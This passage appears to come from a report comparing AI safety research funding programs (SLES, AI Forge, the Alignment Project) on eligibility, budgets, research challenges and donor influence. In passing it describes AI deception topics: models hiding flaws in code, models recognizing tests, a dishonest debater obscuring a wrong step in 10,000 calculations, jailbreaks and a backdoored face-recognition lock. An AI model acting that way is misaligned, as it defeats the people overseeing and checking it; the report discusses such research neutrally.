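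The publication rules were even less settled when people applied. AISI expected to decide any restrictions case by case, depending on the funder and the project's topic. Ordinary grants would generally follow standard reporting rules, while projects with venture capital might have commercial or sensitive information to protect. AISI advised researchers to check with the funder before releasing results.

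This caution is reasonable, because a paper on how AI models hide flaws in code could help someone who wants to hide them. But academics depend on publishing, especially early in their careers, and they had to apply without knowing how much they could publish. At least one team, the ELLIS Institute's, expects few problems and plans to release its test-awareness results as open source, including the code for changing how models behave.

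## How does AI Forge bring agencies, universities and companies together?

AI Forge pays American universities for short research projects on making AI reliable enough for defense and intelligence work. DARPA and the NSF announced it on June 1, 2026, in collaboration with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The agencies provide the basic funding and choose the projects, the universities do the research, and AI companies give advice and should eventually provide access to their models.

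The program goes back to America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan calls for DARPA to lead a program of this kind with US CAISI and the NSF, and names its three research areas: interpretability, control and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack). The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, had earlier recommended that the plan make AI assurance and security a research priority.

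Erwin Gianchandani, who heads the NSF's directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships, represented the agency in the announcement. According to the NSF, that directorate exists to speed up important technologies and make the US more competitive. AI Forge therefore has a more practical aim than SLES.

### The 15 challenges

In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA's report doesn't name the companies. It lists 15 challenges, five in each research area, based on the workshop and on conversations with the people who wrote the Action Plan.

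One challenge is to find out why an AI system failed after a long series of steps. Suppose an AI agent orders spare parts for a fleet of trucks and begins ordering the wrong ones in its third week. The cause might be a misleading message it read on the second day. DARPA wants methods that could trace the failure back to that message without looking inside the model.

DARPA promised to update the challenges every six months, and the second list is quite different from the first. By late November 2026, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the forum's home page, listed nine challenges in four areas. The new area, assurance, includes justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change. It also includes checking scientific results from AI systems that surpass human experts, which was previously an interpretability challenge. Controlling AI systems that do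 research on their own is now a separate challenge, while recording where a system's components came from no longer is.

Frequent updates make sense because a new model can render a research question obsolete within months, but they are hard on applicants. A rejected team can reapply only if its idea fits the new challenges, and a winning team will probably see the list of challenges change before it finishes its 12-month project.

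### Who runs the forum

DARPA leads AI Forge and the NSF co-leads it, according to a diagram in *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), a set of slides by the program's manager at DARPA. US CAISI is a close collaborator. CAISI has since been renamed CAISSI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

| Part of the forum | Who takes part | Main role |
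|---|---|---|
| Governing Council | DARPA and the NSF | Provides management and basic funding, and approves projects |
| Forum manager | Riverside Research, a nonprofit | Runs the competition and negotiates contracts |
| Scientific Advisory Board | AI companies | Advises on challenges and projects, and links teams to models and computing |
| National Security Advisory Board | Defense and security representatives | Supplies problems and examples of use |
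| Research teams | US universities | Carry out the projects |

Winning universities become subcontractors of Riverside Research, which may be faster than the direct NSF grants that SLES winners received. DARPA asked universities in its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), whether they had ever signed a subcontract with government terms within 30 days of being selected. It asked those that had not to explain which terms usually caused the delay.

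### From joining to a Project Venture

AI Forge calls each project it funds a "Project Venture". Before the first competition, DARPA gave universities three weeks in June to describe their staff, facilities and interests in up to eight pages. Each university could send only one response, which a senior official had to approve. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*, the university's research office had to collect and combine information from people across the campus. DARPA received nearly 130 responses and planned to use them to build a list of interested universities.

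A university doesn't need an existing federal contract to join the forum, according to GovSignals, the company that operates its website. Once the university is a member, the process has five main steps:

1. Riverside Research posts a call for proposals to the members.
2. A university submits one abstract of up to five pages, addressing one challenge, with a letter of endorsement from its administration.
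3. The Governing Council chooses some of the teams for a Pitch Day, where they present their projects in person or online.
4. The Council selects the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates their subcontracts.
5. The teams work for 12 months and then demonstrate their results to the Council.

The limit of one abstract per university matters most at large universities. If six groups at Berkeley want to study the truck problem or a similar one, only one of them can submit an abstract to the Council. The rule keeps a few famous universities from dominating the competition, but Berkeley's second-best idea may be better than the best idea somewhere else. The groups that aren't chosen can still join another university's proposal as partners, which AI Forge doesn't count against the limit.

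The website mentions a technical review but doesn't identify the reviewers, and the published steps don't include a panel of outside experts like the NSF's. Applicants therefore don't know whose scientific advice will inform the decision, although they know who will make it.

### The money and the results

In June, DARPA expected projects to cost between $750,000 and $3 million or more, with several awards a year. The limit per project in the first cycle was $1.5 million, including salaries and overhead. SLES had the same limit for its larger projects, but those could last four years. A team that received the maximum from AI Forge would have to spend it four times as fast as a team with a four-year SLES award of the same size.

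If a researcher costs $150,000 a year with overhead, $1.5 million pays for ten people for a year. Few universities can hire ten AI researchers in a month or two, so the money suits groups that already have the staff. It is less suited to training doctoral students, who need funding for several years. The lead researcher must also spend at least 20% of their time on the project throughout the year.

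AI Forge has not published a total budget. Five projects a year at the first-cycle limit would cost $7.5 million, less than the $10 million a year that the NSF planned to spend on SLES. Computing would be extra, because applicants have to estimate it separately from their main budget.

Teams are expected to share what they make. The forum encourages them to use Apache 2.0, a license that lets anyone use, change and sell the software without paying, but they can choose a similar license if the government agrees. In its June request, DARPA told universities not to respond if they could not accept shared intellectual property. Under Apache 2.0, an AI company could download a team's tool and put it in a product without asking permission, which it would need under the Alignment Project's terms.

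AI Forge work must also qualify as fundamental research, which in US policy means research whose results scientists would ordinarily publish. This requirement makes AI Forge unusually open for a defense program, since a rival military could download the same tools. DARPA seems to accept that risk because it wants companies and agencies to adopt the results quickly.

### What the companies contribute

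Companies' clearest contribution so far is the advice they gave at the January workshop. Marge's diagram also links them to model credits, computing, liaison staff and project selection, and assigns basic funding to the government side. No company appears to have announced a cash contribution.

DARPA plans for companies to help fund the research, but its challenges report suggests that much of their money would come later, once the projects have reduced the technical risk enough for companies to invest in the same lines of research. That investment would be a success for the program, but it isn't assured and can't pay for current projects.

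It is also unclear who will pay for the model credits. A company might donate them, or the government might buy them, in which case the company is a supplier and has not helped to fund the research. The companies' advice is still an in-kind contribution, but advice alone hardly makes AI Forge a joint fund.

DARPA offers companies that take part more credibility in national security, a chance to shape how the government checks AI systems, and the help of university researchers. Companies may also learn about university research before any project begins. DARPA told universities that company representatives who joined the forum could see the universities' responses to the June request. These nearly 130 descriptions of university AI research would help a company looking for people to hire or a laboratory to work with.

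No foundation appears in Marge's diagram or among the forum's sponsors, so AI Forge lacks the kind of partner that helped the NSF pay for SLES.

### The first cycle

AI Forge does not seem to have announced any awards from its first cycle. The competition had closed by late August 2026, when the forum's website showed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. DARPA's program page listed no awards in late October. A month later, the forum's home page listed none either and still gave October 23 as the release date for a new schedule.

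The Council may have chosen winners whose contracts were still under negotiation. A few months is short for a research competition, although AI Forge advertises its speed.

The figure of 129 institutions is a better measure of interest than of research under way. It is close to the number of responses to DARPA's June request, so many of the universities may have done little more than respond. If all 129 had submitted an abstract and the Council had selected five, fewer than 4% would have received funding.

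### Research for national security

When DARPA launched the program, it argued that many important problems in national security get too little attention because solving them has no immediate commercial use. This is convincing for some of the challenges, such as building AI agents that handle both secret and unclassified files without carrying information from one to the other. Few commercial customers need exactly that. The argument is weaker for challenges such as making agents easier to correct while they work, because any company that sells agents to banks or hospitals has a reason to solve them.

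The purpose also changes what counts as a good solution. In an office, an AI system that is unsure can usually stop and wait for someone to answer. DARPA is interested in systems that act too quickly for ordinary human oversight, in situations where a pause could lead to deaths. But it also wants models that ask for guidance when the stakes are high. A research team has to satisfy both demands or show when that can't be done.

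Some questions are settled before the research starts. One of the original 15 challenges was to protect systems that keep learning from new data while in use, because an enemy could feed them false data. DARPA stated that the benefits of such learning outweigh the risks. A team could propose ways to make it safer, but a proposal to study whether the military should use it at all would not have fitted the challenge.

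Much of the work would still count as alignment research. For instance, DARPA wants tests that remain informative when a model can recognize it is being tested. The ELLIS Institute is studying the same problem with money from the Alignment Project, and a good answer would help both civilian and military developers.

There seems to be little published criticism of AI Forge so far, perhaps because it has no announced projects. One objection is that better control methods would not prevent a military system from doing harm if its operators intend the wrong thing. Some researchers may stay away for this reason, even if they would gladly work on the same technical question for a civilian agency.

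Universities also have to consider their other partnerships. In October 2026 the Pentagon warned that research institutions could lose federal funding if they work with organizations on its list of foreign entities of concern (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon threatens universities that have ties to 'foreign entities of concern'*). The warning was not specific to AI Forge, but a university with such a partner may consider one year of alignment money small compared with the federal funding it could lose.

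## Who can apply, and where do the grants go?

The Alignment Project accepts applications from any country, while the two American programs fund only American institutions. The table shows who could be the main applicant in each.

| | SLES | AI Forge | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | US only, including community colleges | US only | Any country |
| Nonprofits | US research and educational bodies, such as laboratories and museums | No | Any country |
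| Companies | No | No | Any country, but only some backers accept them |
| Main limit on the lead researcher | One proposal per deadline | At least 20% of their time on the project | An employment contract with the host organization |
| Applications per institution | No limit | One per call | No limit |

Eligibility for SLES depended on the institution's location, and the NSF set no citizenship rule in its solicitation. A Kenyan professor at Ohio State could apply, but an American professor at Oxford could not. To do part of a project at a campus abroad, such as New York University's in Abu Dhabi, an American university had to explain the benefit and why its American campus could not do the same work.

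The AI Security Institute counts as a university any institution that can receive money from its own country's research funding agency. Nonprofits must be registered as nonprofits in their home country. All applicants must pass checks for fraud and financial trouble, and grants sent abroad also require anti-money-laundering checks.

AISI could already fund researchers in other countries without partners. Its own Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 with grants of up to £200,000, accepted foreign universities and nonprofits, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page. Companies could not apply to that fund. The coalition probably changed eligibility mainly by letting companies apply, because some of the new backers were willing to support them.

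The Alignment Project also seems to have no rule like the SLES one that barred the donors' employees from every proposal. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, according to the UK government, and LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, won one of the first grants. AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest during its reviews, but does not appear to have explained how it handled this one.

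### Open to everyone, with conditions

Some of the Alignment Project's other rules narrow the pool of applicants much more than the table suggests. One is the timetable, which gave applicants six weeks, mostly in August, when many universities are on summer break. But AISI made this first step easier by accepting expressions of interest before a university had formally approved them.

The two-week limit for signing the funding agreement is harder to meet for institutions new to British government grants. A university in Brazil or Japan may want its lawyers to read a foreign contract first. Hiring is less of an obstacle, because AISI lets teams that have to recruit start later.

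The lead applicant must also have an employment contract with the host organization for the length of the grant. The contract need not be in place when they apply, which helps people who are changing jobs. For example, Sahar Abdelnabi is one of three principal investigators on the ELLIS Institute's grant but joined the institute in October 2025, after the first deadline.

### A PhD student in India

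Suppose a PhD student in Delhi wants to test whether a model that refuses dangerous requests in English also refuses them in Hindi. She couldn't get funding from SLES or AI Forge, because her university isn't in the United States. Her university would be eligible for the Alignment Project, but she probably couldn't lead the research. The UK AI Security Institute told applicants that PhD students typically don't have the necessary employment contract.

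Her supervisor could apply instead and name her as a collaborator. If she applied in her own name by mistake, that would not rule out the application, because AISI planned to ask any shortlisted student-led team to put forward an employee. The grant could pay her for her work on the project, but not for a whole doctorate. If the project lasted one year and her degree took four, she would need other funding for the remaining three.

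However, she needs to find an employee who wants to lead. If her supervisor works on translation software and has never published on AI safety, the application is weaker, because AISI judges the team's track record. If he isn't interested, she has to persuade someone else at the university or join a team elsewhere.

The rule also treats students differently depending on where they study. Many PhD students in Germany and the Netherlands are university employees, so a student in Amsterdam could lead a project if their contract lasted long enough. An equally good student on a fellowship in Delhi would be ineligible. AISI presumably wants an institution to be clearly responsible for the project lead, but the rule is a poor measure of who can run a research project.

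### An independent researcher in Kenya

AISI welcomed applications from independent researchers who have no employer to sign the grant agreement, but the money has to go to an organization. In one answer, AISI said these researchers would "usually be paired with a sponsoring organisation". In another, it said only that this might happen, case by case.

The application form required applicants to name their organization, give its registration number and confirm that they had the authority to apply on its behalf. AISI's published guidance doesn't cover what someone without an organization should enter, and applicants could ask questions only until August 13.

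He would be safer finding a host himself. Say he needs a salary of £50,000 for one year. The flat rate for overheads brings the grant to £60,000, or £5,000 a month. Because the fund pays in arrears, the host might need about £10,000 of its own money to cover costs until the fund pays. A large university could afford that, but might not want to employ a stranger in exchange for £10,000 in overheads. A small Kenyan nonprofit might be glad to have him but struggle to wait for the money.

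He could also register his own nonprofit. It would meet the formal definition, but a new organization without accounts might not pass the financial checks.

Joining someone else's project would be much simpler. Collaborators don't have to belong to the host organization and can be individual consultants. The host pays and takes responsibility for them. This is a realistic way for researchers in Nairobi to get into the fund, but they would usually work on a question that someone in another city has chosen.

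### A British start-up

A start-up in Manchester sells software that monitors AI agents and warns their users when an agent ignores an instruction. It can apply to the Alignment Project if it finds a backer that accepts companies, perhaps one that wants to invest instead of giving a grant. Moving quickly is easier for this company than for a university because its staff are already in place and its directors can sign an agreement the day it arrives.

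The UK's Subsidy Control Act 2022 restricts public support that could give one business an unfair advantage over others. An organization that sells goods or services in a market may count as an "enterprise" under the act. AISI warned that an enterprise might be ineligible for a grant if, over three financial years, it had received more than £315,000 in "minimal financial assistance", a category of small public subsidies.

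If the start-up has already received £350,000 of this kind of support, it is probably ineligible. If it has received £200,000, it passes AISI's test, but under the act, the new grant also counts toward the limit, so the company could accept only another £115,000 under this exemption. Even a start-up that had never received public money could not use the exemption to accept the average Alignment Project grant of £450,000.

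The limit generally doesn't apply to universities and nonprofits, although AISI said a research body that sells AI models, for example, might count as an enterprise. A professor who owns a spin-off company can apply through either the company or the university. If the professor applies through the university, the limit is unlikely to matter and the money will typically come as a grant.

It is less clear what happens to a company that is over the limit but has attracted one of the coalition's private investors. Private investment is not a public subsidy, but AISI applied the condition to all enterprises seeking grants, whichever backer they hope will fund them.

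### From 42 countries to eight

Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries applied to the first round, according to the AI Security Institute. The UK government said the 60 winning projects came from eight countries but did not name the countries. If both figures count countries in the same way, no applicants from the other 34 countries received grants.

Announcements by AISI, CIFAR and the ELLIS Institute describe eight of the projects. Five are in Canada, including LawZero's project in Montreal and the four that CIFAR funds. Two are in the United States, one led by economists at Yale and MIT and one by researchers at Stanford. The ELLIS Institute's project is in Germany. These eight are a poor guide to the other 52, because AISI chose its three examples to show the range of the research and CIFAR announced every project it funded.

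AISI has also published a full list of winners. Counting them by country would show where the projects are. Working out whether applicants from some countries had a better chance would also require the number of applications from each country, which AISI does not seem to have published.

The 800 applications came from 42 countries, and the grants went to eight. The competition may have favored a few rich countries, but the same result could arise if every application had an equal chance. Suppose that five countries sent almost all of the applications and the other 37 sent one each. With a success rate of 7.5%, about three of those 37 countries would win a grant, making eight countries in total with the five that applied most.

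If the 37 countries sent three applications each, about eight of them should have won at least one grant, bringing the total to about 13 countries. A total of only eight would then suggest that applications from the smaller countries did worse than average, but the reason could be bias, less experience with alignment research, or difficulty finding a host.

The number of countries also understates the fund's reach. If the researcher in Nairobi worked as a consultant on a project at a British university, the official figure would probably include only Britain. The number of projects doesn't show how much money each country received, either. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, so a country with one large project could have received as much as another with 20 small ones.

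### The Canadian route

According to Brooks, four researchers received grants from the C$1 million reserved for Canadian work. At the University of Toronto, Zhijing Jin is using game theory to look for safety guarantees when several AI agents work together, and Yonatan Kahn is using simulated particle physics to study how AI models learn. At the University of Alberta, Linglong Kong is testing whether further training can reliably correct a model's bad behavior after release, and Bei Jiang is estimating how often models fail in ways too rare for ordinary tests to catch.

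The Canadian route mostly funded established researchers. Brooks lists Jin, Kong and Jiang as Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, positions in a national program that CIFAR runs. Amii (2026), the Alberta research institute where Kong and Jiang are fellows, describes the two Toronto researchers as chairs too, which would mean all four hold the position. The chairs are meant for leading AI researchers, who would be strong candidates in any competition, so this is not necessarily favoritism. But the separate money seems to have done little to bring in unknown applicants.

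Whether the Canadian money helped Canada depends on whether the four projects would have been funded without it. If the fund's other backers would have paid for them anyway, the Canadian money freed about £550,000, slightly more than one average grant, for projects in any country. If the four would otherwise have been rejected, Canada gained four projects. LawZero is not on CIFAR's list, so Canadian applicants could evidently win grants without the national route.

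### Is Australia's money tied to Australian work?

There is no public sign that a share of the Alignment Project is reserved for Australians. Australia's AI Safety Institute lists support for AI safety research among its activities, and one of its goals is to shape AI development "in Australia's interests", but it doesn't mention such a share. Australia and the UK agreed in May 2026 to do joint research on measuring and managing AI risks, but the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) doesn't connect this agreement with the fund.

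An unpublished contract could still contain a condition, especially as the size of the contribution is not public either. But it seems more likely that there is none. Canada announced both its restriction and its winners, and an Australian minister with local winners would have had good reason to do the same.

### Should governments fund only their own researchers?

Governments have good reasons to keep research money at home. Canadian voters, for example, can more easily see what they are getting from a laboratory in Edmonton than from one in Tübingen. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, defended the four Canadian grants partly on economic grounds, saying they were "building long-term economic resilience" and strengthening the country's position in responsible AI.

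A government that wants to regulate AI needs people nearby who understand it. A grant to a local university helps to train them, and some may later advise the government or work for it. Local grants are also easier to supervise. If a project fails and the funder wants some of its money back, it can more easily pursue a university under the same legal system.

A government may also be willing to contribute to a joint fund only if its money goes to applicants in its own country. A Canadian minister might have found it hard to justify spending C$1 million on laboratories in California, but could easily justify the same sum for Toronto and Alberta. If Canada would otherwise have contributed nothing, the restriction left applicants from other countries no worse off.

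The main counterargument is that a country can benefit from alignment research without hosting it. If the ELLIS Institute finds a reliable way to tell when a model has recognized that it is being tested, AISI can use the method as soon as the institute releases it. British taxpayers paid for that project, and they may get more from it than from a weaker one in Britain. When the UK government launched the fund, it similarly argued that responsible AI development needs "a co-ordinated global approach".

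Restrictions also do more harm in a small field. A country that limits its cancer research grants to its own universities still has thousands of specialists to choose from. In alignment it might have a few dozen, and the best person for a given problem is quite likely to live elsewhere. That person may be in a country like Kenya, whose government isn't among the fund's backers and so has no national share to offer.

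The case for open competition seems stronger when anyone can read and use the research. Restricting who can apply makes more sense when researchers have to work closely with their own government, as AI Forge's teams may have to with defense agencies.

Canada's restriction does little harm to the Alignment Project, because it applies to only C$1 million, about 2% of the £27 million total. But if every government in the coalition insisted on the same terms, researchers would compete mostly against others from their own country, and the Alignment Project would be little more than a shared application form for several national programs.

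## Who decides which questions the fund asks?

A researcher eligible for a grant still needs a question the funder wants answered. Funders can influence those questions at six points, from writing the call to deciding whether to issue another. The NSF formally controlled most of these points in SLES. AISI has the largest role in the Alignment Project, but backers and advisers also have some influence.

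| Point of influence | SLES | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the call | The NSF, after negotiations with Open Philanthropy | AISI, with some outside help |
| Excluding topics | The NSF, in the solicitation | AISI, case by case when the scope is unclear |
| Choosing reviewers | NSF program officers | AISI's own researchers review the first stage; it is unclear who chooses the later panel |
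| Coaching applicants | No formal coaching | AISI's research sponsors |
| Selecting projects | The NSF | A selection board, though backers may also use their own scoring |
| Deciding on renewal | Each partner, for its own money | AISI and each backer, for their own money |

Writing the call for proposals probably matters most, because reviewers can choose only among the proposals they receive. If 40 researchers have good ideas for defending AI systems against attackers but the call excludes that subject, none of them will apply, and there will be no low scores or rejection letters to show that the funder turned the subject down. A donor that helps draft the call can therefore have a large effect on what gets studied, even without a vote on the awards.

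Coaching from a research sponsor has a smaller and later effect. If a game theorist proposed to study bargaining between AI systems, for example, her sponsor might suggest that she instead study two systems arguing in front of a human judge, which is closer to AISI's own work. The advice may well be good, but she would find it hard to ignore, even though the sponsor has no say in the final decision.

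### What the NSF asked for

A fixed set of tests can't cover every condition, so the NSF wanted ways to cope with "unknown unknowns", hazards that developers fail to foresee. One way is to monitor a system while people use it. For example, software that reads X-rays might detect that images from a new scanner differ from its training data and send them to a radiologist.

The NSF also invited work on the computations that lead learned models to their answers. Researchers who look inside the X-ray software might find that it identifies pneumonia partly by a label that one hospital prints on its films. The software could then pass every test that uses that hospital's images and fail everywhere else. The NSF was also interested in methods for repairing such a model by changing those computations directly.

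Besides robots, these NSF invitations included general-purpose models that other developers adapt for many uses. That description fits the large language models behind chatbots.

Two of the four exclusions kept out only machine learning research that ignored safety, while the other two also affected researchers who care about safety.

One of these ruled out proposals that would increase safety mainly by improving standard measures of performance, such as accuracy. Suppose a team halves the number of people that a delivery drone's camera fails to recognize. The drone will have fewer accidents, but any drone company would want that improvement anyway. A method that makes the drone land when fog has made its camera unreliable would fit better.

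The program's advocates welcomed this rule. Their announcement, *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, described it as excluding research with high "capabilities externalities", or side effects that make AI more powerful in general. Some safety researchers want to avoid such side effects because they could bring dangerous systems sooner. A commenter replied that the rule excludes less than the announcement suggests, which seems right. For example, a tool for inspecting models might help a company find out why its model is bad at mathematics and build a stronger one. The NSF could still fund the tool, because its contribution to safety doesn't depend on better test scores.

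The other exclusion covered research on securing systems against adversaries. Under the NSF's rules, a team could study why a self-driving car misses a stop sign half covered by snow, but not why it misses one that someone has put stickers on to fool it. The exclusion probably also kept out work on "jailbreaks", the tricks people use to make chatbots ignore their safety training. The NSF had a separate program for cybersecurity, so it may only have wanted to avoid funding the same subject twice.

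Researchers could still use hostile tests to find accidental failures. According to the NSF, one of the first awards went to a University of Virginia project with "adversarial" in its title, which looks for rare but realistic scenarios in which self-driving software fails.

### What AISI asked for

AISI wanted specialists from other fields to apply, so it arranged its priorities by discipline. A psychologist could go straight to a list of questions about human judgment without first learning how AI researchers divide up the subject.

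UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* page asks how to train models with human feedback when the people giving it make predictable mistakes. If judges tend to prefer confident answers, a model may learn to sound confident when it is wrong. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* page is about why a model can do well in training and then act unsafely in a different setting. UK AISI's game theory questions include whether results about AI systems that argue with each other depend on how researchers model the limits on the systems' reasoning.

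| | SLES | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Harmful failures of any system that learns | Safety and security risks from misaligned AI |
| Looking inside models | Invited, as something safety may require "in some instances" | In scope |
| Defense against attackers | Excluded | In scope if it is linked to AI safety |
| Safety gained mainly through better general performance | Excluded | No such rule in the application guidance |
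| Kind of evidence | Mathematical or empirical, with a plan to validate it | Theory or experiment, with no preference |

The Alignment Project's main concern, AI systems that act against people's intentions, makes it narrower than SLES in one respect. An electricity grid controller that fails during an unusual storm was a natural subject for SLES, but it would be a poor fit for the Alignment Project unless the researchers could connect it to that concern. However, the UK AI Security Institute accepted non-technical research, such as policy studies, if it matched the fund's priorities.

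*Our priority research areas*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), invites proposals on problems outside AISI's list and refers applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. But applicants had to choose a priority area on the form, and AISI referred to the priorities in two of its five criteria, relevance and actionability. Someone with an idea outside the list had to use some of the 500 words allowed for the problem and solution to explain why it belonged.

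The NSF's call set firm boundaries but left much open within them. AISI's call had looser boundaries, but it described in detail many of the questions AISI wanted answered. A detailed list can influence even researchers who are free to ignore it, because it's easier to write a proposal about a problem the funder has already explained.

### Whose ideas are in the SLES call?

The NSF has not published drafts of the solicitation, so any claim about who contributed which passage is an inference from similar wording.

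The NSF's solicitation most closely matches a paper that Open Philanthropy did not write, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which proposed a research agenda for machine learning. The solicitation opens with AI systems that "rapidly increase in size, acquire new capabilities, and are deployed in high-stakes settings", and the paper's abstract opens with nearly the same three phrases in the same order. Both texts also use the unusual word "pointwise" to criticize testing on individual cases, and both recommend monitoring for anomalies and preparing for rare, extreme events.

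Whoever drafted the solicitation had very probably read the paper, but they did not adopt all of it. Much of the agenda that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed concerns attackers. One of their examples is a face-recognition lock secretly trained to open for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewelry, and SLES would probably have excluded research on preventing that.

Open Philanthropy's published priorities are easier to find in the passage on internal logic. In late 2021, it invited proposals for grants of up to $1 million in four areas of alignment research. One was interpretability, which the researcher Chris Olah described in *Interpretability* (Bergal and Beckstead, 2021). Olah argued that ordinary testing can catch the problems people anticipate, but finding the others may require researchers to "reverse engineer" a network into steps people can understand. The NSF made the same argument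 in 2023, when it asked for "reverse-engineering" to find behavior that outside testing would miss.

This similarity is suggestive, but the NSF could have got the idea elsewhere. Interpretability was already an active field, and the 2021 agenda for machine learning also included searching models for hidden functions. The phrase "competently achieving unintended objectives" is even harder to trace. Beckstead and Bergal, who ran Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, called a similar problem "competent misgeneralization", and Hendrycks and colleagues wrote about "competent errors".

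Open Philanthropy's other areas in 2021 were measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, and making AI truthful and honest. The NSF named none of these as a priority, although some projects on them could have qualified. Its call mentioned interpretability, but with the caveat "in some instances". If Open Philanthropy had largely dictated the call, the NSF would probably have included more of these areas.

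Excluding attackers may also have gone against Open Philanthropy's wishes. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) lists 21 research areas, and the first group is about deliberately trying to make AI systems misbehave. Jailbreaks and backdoors, such as the one in the jewelry example, are among Open Philanthropy's favorite topics. But this call came two years after SLES opened, and the organization's priorities may have changed.

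On this evidence, Open Philanthropy may have secured a place for one of its main interests in a program that otherwise suited the NSF.

### AISI's own agenda

The Alignment Project's questions can be traced to the research agenda that UK AISI published for its alignment team in May 2025, less than three months before the project's launch. The team planned to take a proposed method for aligning AI and sketch a "safety case", a structured argument that a system built with the method would be safe. Gaps in the argument would show where more research was needed. The team would turn some of those gaps into well-defined problems for established fields, then fund specialists who had never worked on alignment. The team thought the existing problems could occupy ten times as many theorists as were working on alignment at the time.

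The Alignment Project follows this plan closely, with other organizations' money added. Its call even includes many of the same problems.

The team was first interested in making AI systems honest, especially through debate, in which AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge. Developers try to design the debate so that honest, accurate answers win. This could help people supervise systems that know more than they do, because judging an argument is often easier than working out the answer.

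However, a dishonest system may be able to win by making its argument too complicated to check. Suppose it claims that a bridge is safe and supports this with 10,000 steps of calculation, one of which is wrong. Its opponent may correctly object that the bridge is unsafe but be unable to find the wrong step in any reasonable time. AISI's team calls this the problem of obfuscated arguments. The problem suits complexity theorists, who study how much work problems require. On its *Computational Complexity Theory* page, UK AISI asks them for guarantees, or proofs of impossibility, for methods in which weaker judges supervise stronger systems.

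In a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, UK AISI acknowledged that many of the alignment questions focus on debate and related methods. It said some areas have more detail largely because its own teams or their collaborators had worked on them, not because they are more important, and promised to improve the other areas in later versions. In 2025, Open Philanthropy likewise described its list as biased toward subjects its grant evaluators knew.

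In the same post, AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community underrates. That is a good use of a new fund if AISI is right about which areas are underrated. But researchers often believe their own specialty is underrated, and AISI both wrote the list of areas and ran the competition.

A single agenda has advantages. A complexity theorist who has never read about alignment needs someone to turn it into a problem in complexity theory, and a panel drawn from 16 backers might have produced only a vague list of themes. But if the agenda is wrong and debate doesn't work, projects in several disciplines could lose some of their value at once. One reader of the May agenda, however, didn't expect debate to succeed but thought the smaller problems would be useful anyway.

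People outside AISI helped to write at least one part of the call. *Research Areas in AI Control (The Alignment Project by UK AISI)* (Stastny, Korbak and colleagues, 2025) lists "Buck", with no surname, as an author. This is presumably Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and advises the Alignment Project. Redwood specializes in control, so he was an obvious person to ask, but his involvement would mean that the head of a possible applicant probably helped to write the questions.

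### Does a donor's money buy too much influence?

Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of the planned $20 million budget for SLES, but the call for proposals governed the whole budget. Critics of such arrangements argue that a private donor can use a fairly small gift to change how an agency spends public money. The donor is unelected, and taxpayers cannot easily tell which parts of a public program it wanted.

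Open Philanthropy could also have given its $5 million directly to researchers and chosen every project. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) records $16.6 million for projects that came out of the 2021 call, more than three times the gift to SLES, with some recipients at universities such as Princeton and Stanford. Through the NSF, Open Philanthropy had limited influence over four times as much money as it gave. If more than a quarter of the SLES money went to questions it cared about, the gift bought more research on those questions than direct grants would have, though perhaps not the exact projects it would have picked.

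Some critics of Open Philanthropy worry about its wider role in Washington. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon described how Open Philanthropy funded fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. One critic he quoted, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, objected to a push to treat long-term risk as the only thing that matters. The article was about policy staff, not research grants, but a donor that helps write a call for proposals is open to the same complaint.

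This complaint is part of a longer dispute between researchers in AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call it the "Distraction Argument", which holds that concern about unlikely but extreme risks takes money, talent and attention away from harms that AI already causes, especially to marginalized groups. They studied 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that about 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities. When a donor from one community helps to write a call, people in the other may therefore know few of the applicants and see little of their own work in it. The study covers only co-authorship, so it does not show that donors caused the split.

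The format of a call for proposals can also favor one research community. Roytburg and Miller note that engineers often find ethics researchers' recommendations hard to express in technical terms. SLES required proposals to define safety precisely and give a method for checking it. A team studying software that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime could define an acceptable error rate for different groups of defendants. But the required sections would make it hard to ask whether courts should use such software at all.

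The NSF still included present harms. It named criminal justice among the settings it cared about, and one of the first 11 projects, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, is meant partly to prevent bias and discrimination.

Gifts to research are also common in American science. Fiona Murray, who studies innovation at MIT, estimated in *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities* (2013) that philanthropy provided almost 30% of research funds at leading universities. SLES is unusual because the money passed through a public agency and its peer review. A foundation that gives $5 million straight to a university laboratory has much more control over what the laboratory studies, and usually attracts less criticism.

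The strongest argument in the NSF's defense is that it kept control of the reviews and awards. That protected applicants from favoritism, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about the call for proposals, which the partners had agreed on before the reviews began.

The solicitation also made the terms public, whereas a donor's private call to an agency director leaves no record. But the year of negotiations is still private. If the NSF had published even a short summary of what each side asked for, outsiders would not have to guess at the donor's influence by comparing phrases.

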